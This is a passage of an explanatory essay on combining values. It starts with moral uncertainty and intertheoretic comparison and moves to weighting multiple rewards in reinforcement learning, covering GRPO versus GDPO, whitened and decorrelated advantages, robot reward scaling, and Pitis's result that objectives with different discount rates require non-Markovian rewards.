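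2. An extra dollar is now worth 1/60 by the first theory and 1/40 by the second. To equate them, we multiply the first theory by 60 and the second by 40, and the best division becomes $69 and $31.
3. The next step gives $77 and $23, and the second cause's share continues to fall towards zero.

A dollar is worth more to a cause that receives less, so the unit of that cause's theory becomes smaller. The commenter concluded that the method was unsuitable for moral uncertainty. Armstrong objected that a dollar measures a theory only near the agent's present situation, so two nearly identical theories could get very different weights.

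Other proposals put theories on a common scale by using a moral judgement that the theories share. Jennifer Carr describes several in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Jacob Ross looks for two outcomes whose difference in value isn't in dispute and makes that difference equal in both theories. Christian Tarsney looks for a source of value that both theories recognise, such as pleasure.

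But theories may share more than one judgement. Average and total utilitarianism both rank worlds with a single person by that person's well-being. Armstrong's first calculation implicitly equated the theories on those worlds, which is why both gave 2 to the single person. The theories also agree about worlds with exactly a thousand people, and equating them on those worlds instead divides total utilitarianism's numbers by 1,000 and reverses the choice. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that total utilitarianism would decide almost every real choice about population if the theories were equated on one-person worlds, and average utilitarianism would if they were equated on worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

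The same thing happens to someone who thinks a chicken is equally likely to matter as much as a human or only a millionth as much. If a human is worth 1 on both views, a chicken is worth about 0.5 on average, so a human matters about twice as much. If a chicken is worth 1 on both views, a human is worth about 500,000 on average, so a human matters about 500,000 times as much.

Some theories share nothing that could serve as an anchor, such as Carr's example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only virtue does. Other theories may have no units, because they only rank options. Carr doubts that such a theory could be credible. It could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the gap between the donations and the bombing is much larger than the gap between the two donations. She suggests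 that many theories that seem only to rank options actually have vague units, and she represents each by a set of utility functions instead of one.

### Carr's proposal to do without theories

In 2020 Carr proposed a way to avoid comparing theories. The agent doesn't divide its credence among theories, but among possible values for each option, where the value is whatever the correct moral function assigns to it. If a is an option and λ a possible value, the expected value of a is

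the sum, over every λ, of (credence that the value of a is λ) × λ.

Only one function is correct, so the sum contains only one unit. An agent unsure of an option's value is then like someone unsure of a room's temperature who considers several possible readings in degrees Celsius.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, accepts the calculation but asks how an agent could arrive at such credences. He imagines someone who can't decide whether to eat fish because Peter Singer and W. D. Ross would give different answers. This person finds a blog post in which Singer recommends maximising one function and an old manuscript in which Ross recommends another. The person could give each function a credence of one half without thinking about theories, but would still need an exchange rate between the functions, having no reason to believe that they use the same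 unit.

Aboodi thinks that the proposal can work when one person constructs all the possibilities. His example, Inti, has conflicting intuitions about eating the fish in front of her. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible, and sets the value of eating at 1 and that of a neutral action at 0. On this scale, going without the fish is worth −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Keeping the same unit in mind, she still values going without at −1, but eating falls to −6. She considers the two assumptions equally likely:

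| | Suffering negligible | Suffering matters fully | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |
| Avoid | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Inti should avoid the fish. If the second column had used a unit five times larger, its entries would have been −1.2 and −0.2. Adding them to the first column without converting them would have given −0.1 for eating and −0.6 for avoiding, so she would have eaten the fish. Using one unit throughout prevented this mistake. Aboodi points out that the comparison would be just as justified if she described the two columns as moral theories.

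## A learning agent trained on several rewards

Engineers who train AI systems routinely add up scores that have no natural common unit. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a number, the reward, for what its actions achieve. Over many rounds, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it tends to take actions that earn more reward.

Engineers usually want several things at once. A language model, which is a program that generates text, may get one reward for a correct answer, another for following a required format and another for being brief. The usual practice is to give each reward a weight and train the model on the sum:

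r = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + wₙ × rₙ.

The sum is meant to express what the engineers want, so their preferences would have to justify adding the rewards and supply a common scale. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, complains that people often combine objectives without clear justification.

### What a weight of 0.9 can do

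Suppose a model writes four answers to one question. One reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other scores style from 0 to 100. The engineers care mostly about correctness, so they weight it 0.9 and style 0.1.

| Answer | Correct | Style | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 2.9 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 6.0 |
| C | 1 | 40 | 4.9 |
| D | 0 | 80 | 8.0 |

Both wrong answers have higher totals than both correct ones. Adding a constant to every style score wouldn't change this ranking, and the same is true of any sub-utility. A reward's influence on the total depends on how much it varies, and is its weight times its standard deviation, which is 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.52 for correctness and 0.1 × 25.8 = 2.58 for style. (These are sample standard deviations, so the sum of squared differences is divided by three instead of four.) Style therefore has about five times the influence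 of correctness, although its weight is only a ninth as large.

### Adding first or standardising first

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and GRPO adds up each answer's rewards and then standardises the totals within the group:

A = (total − mean of the totals) / standard deviation of the totals.

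The result, A, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with larger changes when the advantage is further from zero.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed doing these steps in the opposite order. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardises each reward within the group and then adds:

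Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ) / standard deviation of rₖ, for each reward k

A = w₁ × A₁ + w₂ × A₂ + … + wₙ × Aₙ.

GDPO finally standardises A over the whole batch of questions, which keeps the numbers from growing as engineers add rewards. The two methods disagree about all four answers in the example:

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO, before the last step |
|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −1.20 | 0.66 |
| B (wrong) | 0.26 | −0.74 |
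| C (correct) | −0.26 | 0.74 |
| D (wrong) | 1.20 | −0.66 |

With GRPO, the model learns to write stylish wrong answers. With GDPO, it learns to write correct ones.

Liu and colleagues emphasise a different problem, which arises even when the rewards have the same range. Suppose there are two rewards of 0 or 1 and the model writes two answers per question. On the first question, the answers' totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. On the second question, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. The better answer satisfied one requirement on the first question and both on the second, but GRPO gives it the same advantage both times. GDPO also gives −0.71 and 0.71 on the first question, but it gives −1.41 and 1.41 on the second.

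GRPO's division doesn't change which answer ranks higher within a group, because it is a positive affine transformation of the totals. But it loses the size of the gap relative to other questions, and so how strongly each question should influence training. GDPO keeps more of this information, but not all of it. Suppose two of three answers satisfy only the format requirement and the other satisfies only the length requirement. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO preserves the difference, but its standardised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for format and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for length, which also add up to zero for each answer when weighted equally.

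GDPO in effect applies the variance rule for moral theories to rewards. It computes a new scale for every question, so its exchange rates shift as they do for an agent that rescales its theories for every choice. A reward that barely varies among the answers to one question gets a large multiplier for that question. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51 for style, GDPO turns the scores into −0.71 and 0.71, the same values it would give scores of 0 and 1.

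### What happened when Liu and colleagues compared them

In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained small language models to call external tools, using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Each model wrote four answers to each question, and the results are averages over five training runs. In another, they trained models on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for keeping the answer within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table includes results on AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, and gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

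| Test and model size | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5 | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calls, 3 | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, 1.5 | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7 | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
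| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

In all four cases GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, so we can prefer it without an exchange rate between them. But on an easier set of mathematics problems, the larger model was right 94.1% of the time after GRPO and 93.9% after GDPO. On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter but less accurate than those of the original models.

Subtracting the mean and skipping the division is a simpler way to distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-calling task with the smaller model. Accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's, but the model got the format right 0% of the time.

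They also tested whether changing the weights had the effect an engineer would expect. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The models had learned to earn almost all of the length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps, because writing less is easier than solving harder problems. When a model can earn one reward without losing much of the others, it will do so at almost any positive weight.

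Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward itself, giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With GDPO, this change raised the larger model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on the new reward also had a steadier effect.

The new reward gives a short answer an extra point only if it is correct, so the reward is no longer a sum of separate scores for correctness and length. If engineers have no use for short wrong answers, their preferences were never additive in correctness and length, and no weight on the old length reward could have expressed them.

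### When one reward drowns out another

Some rewards have a scale that nobody chose and that follows from how they are calculated. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems without telling them the correct answers. One reward, the answer vote, was the share of the model's attempts that reached the same answer, so it lay between 0 and 1. The other measured how confidently the model chose each token, on a scale that depends on the size of the model's vocabulary.

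They gave the rewards equal weights and compared adding before standardising with standardising before adding, keeping everything else the same. When they added first, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence as the answer vote on the gradient (the direction and size of the adjustment to the model), and the vote had almost no effect. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, peaked at 69.4%, against 73.0% when they standardised first. They trained each version only once, so chance may explain some of the gap in accuracy, but the imbalance in the gradient is direct evidence that equal weights didn't give equal influence.

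Putting the agreement and confidence rewards on a common scale did not make them good rewards. When Joarder and colleagues standardised each reward but left out an additional safeguard against overconfidence, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56.6% to 1.1% within 20 training steps. A model can agree with itself and be confident but still be wrong, however the two rewards are weighted.

Other developers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for information before answering.

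### Correcting for correlated and skewed rewards

Standardised rewards can still overlap. If accurate answers also tend to be well formatted, then adding a reward for each counts their shared variation twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, remove the correlation before adding, by a calculation called whitening. For two rewards with weights a and b and correlation ρ, whitening replaces the weights with

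a′ = p × a − q × b and b′ = p × b − q × a,

where p is half the sum of 1/√(1 − ρ) and 1/√(1 + ρ), and q is half their difference. Without correlation, p is 1 and q is 0, so nothing changes. As the correlation grows, each reward's new weight loses more on account of the other.

The smaller weight becomes negative when the correlation ρ is greater than 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. When ρ is 0.98, p is 3.89 and q is 3.18, so the new weights are 2.94 and −2.01. Training then discourages something the engineers said they wanted. Olaleye and colleagues saw this in a mathematics experiment, where the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

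On tool calling, their method achieved a higher average training reward, the measure it was optimising, than GDPO did. With three rewards, the average was 3.8% higher, and the method scored higher in all seven paired runs. With four, the average was 3.9% higher, and the method scored higher in all three. But its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower with three rewards, though not statistically significantly, and 0.03 lower with four, where they evaluated only two runs. The method also standardises over the whole batch instead of within each question, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of whitening.

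Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that whether to correct for correlation depends on what a weight means. If a weight is the value of one unit of a reward, the plain sum is right even if the rewards are correlated. If it is how much influence one uncorrelated part of the signal should have, whitening is right. Engineers who value accuracy and good formatting separately have reason to use the plain sum, just as the tenant could add values for location and rent although the two were correlated.

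Skewed rewards cause another difficulty. Suppose one answer out of eight earns 1 and the others earn 0. Standardising gives the successful answer 2.47 and each of the others −0.35, so half of the total adjustment depends on a single answer. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, replace standardisation with a method that works as follows:

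1. Put the answers in order of their score on one reward.
2. Take a logarithm of the gap between each pair of neighbouring scores, which shrinks large gaps more than small ones.
3. Use these gaps to place the answers along a bell curve.
4. Repeat this for each reward, then whiten the results and add them.

Bai and colleagues used the method to train Meituan's model LongCat-Flash on mathematics, programming, writing and following instructions. They report that the model improved at writing and following instructions and remained broadly competitive at reasoning and programming.

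The paper also introduces a measure of how efficiently a method combines rewards. Part of the measure assumes that every standardised reward should have equal influence, so it falls from 1 to 0.8 when one reward has three times the influence of another. That drop makes sense if the weights are accidental, but not if engineers chose them to express what they want.

### A scale for learning or a scale for preferences

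Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, deliberately avoid standardising each reward. They train simulated robots with rewards for completing a task and penalties for things like excessive force in the joints. Standardising each one separately, they argue, would eliminate the relative scale between them. They instead divide all of the advantages by the same number:

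Aₖ′ = (Aₖ − mean of Aₖ) / standard deviation of (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ).

Dividing every reward by the standard deviation of their sum gives the sum a standard deviation of 1, which helps to keep training stable, and preserves the ratios the designer set between the rewards. The uniqueness result for additive value functions allows this rescaling.

Suppose a designer gives a robot 1 point for hitting a target and subtracts 0.01 for each unit of wear on its joints, so a hit is worth 100 units of wear. Across the robot's attempts, the reward for hits has a standard deviation of 0.5 and wear has a standard deviation of 5 units. If the designer standardises the two separately and weights them equally, a hit counts for 1/0.5 = 2 and a unit of wear for 1/5 = 0.2, so a hit is worth only 10 units of wear. If the robot then learns to move more consistently and the standard deviation of wear falls to 1,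 a hit is worth only 2 units. The robot now has much more reason to protect its joints at the expense of hitting the target, even though the designer's opinion about wear hasn't changed.

Munn and colleagues' method collected more reward than a standard algorithm on 10 of 13 benchmark tasks, with an average improvement of about 4.6%. Besides keeping the ratios, the method detects when two rewards pull the robot's behaviour in opposite directions, and removes the part of a penalty's effect that works against the task. A version that estimated each reward separately but didn't resolve these conflicts gained only 2.1% on the 13 tasks, and lost 12% on two others with additional objectives. These results aren't evidence that keeping the ratios works better than standardising, because resolving conflicts may account for some of the gain and none of the versions standardised each reward separately.

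The disagreement is about what the scale is for. Joarder and colleagues needed a scale that let the model learn from both rewards, and had no view about how many units of confidence a unit of agreement was worth. Standardising therefore removed only a difference in scale that came from how the rewards were measured. For the robot, it would have erased the designer's view of how much each reward should count. Neither procedure can detect whether the numbers it receives reflect a preference, so engineers have to decide this before choosing one.

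Better learning also can't settle the matter when the results involve a trade-off. When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the model's accuracy on AIME rose by 4.6 points, but the rate at which it exceeded the length limit rose by 12.1 points. Someone who pays for every token might reasonably prefer the earlier model.

### Rewards with different discount rates

So far, a designer with a definite exchange rate could always write down a suitable sum. This may be impossible when rewards are spread over time. Agents that act over many steps usually discount later rewards, multiplying each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

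Suppose an agent will arrive at a fork in one step and can collect only one of two rewards there. Reward 1 pays 1 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Reward 2 pays 1.5 and has a factor of 0.5. The agent gives them equal weights:

| When the agent compares them | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step before the fork | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | Reward 1 |
| At the fork, clock restarted | 1 | 1.5 | Reward 2 |
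| At the fork, elapsed time remembered | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | Reward 1 |

The agent plans to take reward 1. If it restarts its clock on arrival, neither reward is delayed any longer, so it switches to reward 2. If it remembers that one step has passed, it can multiply the weights by 0.9 and 0.5 and keep to its plan.

Pitis proved that this conflict is general. Suppose that the agent meets the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, with its objectives in place of people, and that its preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow. If the objectives can have different discount factors, no overall preference that depends only on the current state can meet all these conditions. (Pitis also assumes that every objective has some influence on the result.)

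Harsanyi's theorem does much of the work in the proof. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the future from tomorrow onwards, according to two objectives. By the theorem, the agent's overall value tomorrow is w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂, with the same weights in every state. Today, each objective discounts the future at its own rate, so the part of the overall value that depends on the future is

w₁ × γ₁ × V₁ + w₂ × γ₂ × V₂.

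But an agent that follows a single reward has a single discount factor γ, and to keep to its plans it must value the same future at

γ × (w₁ × V₁ + w₂ × V₂).

These can agree for every possible future only if γ₁ and γ₂ both equal γ. If they do, the ordinary weighted sum works. Otherwise, the reward has to depend on the past.

Pitis illustrates the cost of ignoring this with an agent that can work or play at every step. Play pays 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work pays 0.3 with a factor of 0.9:

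| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but tomorrow it sees the same table and plays again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. An agent that remembers one step of elapsed time multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9. Playing once more before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so it starts work.

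The agent needs to store only one number for each objective, rather than its whole history. At every step, it multiplies each number by that objective's discount factor. If the current state includes these numbers, the reward can again depend only on the state.

The drawback is that the agent follows its first preferences forever. In the example of the fork, after ten steps reward 2 has only about 0.3% of its original weight relative to reward 1. Keeping the first preferences is hard to defend if the agent serves people whose wishes change, or successive generations of people. Pitis therefore suggests letting the memory fade. In a variant where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, an agent with full memory plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its original preferences. With no memory, it plays for five steps and then once every ten steps, which is worth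 2.635. With a memory that keeps 90% of its influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.105. This last agent doesn't follow its first plan exactly, but it loses little by its original preferences and can still respond to its new ones.

Abel and colleagues found other goals that no reward based only on the current state can express, as did Skalse and Abate in work published around the same time as Pitis's. The training methods of 2025 and 2026 described above avoid the problem of discount rates by not letting them differ. GRPO and GDPO score each answer as a whole, and Munn and colleagues use one discount factor for every reward. Pitis's example of a household robot that serves both Alice and her husband Bob is harder, because there is no reason to expect a couple to be equally patient. The designer could impose one discount rate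 on both, but that would overrule at least one person's preferences about time.
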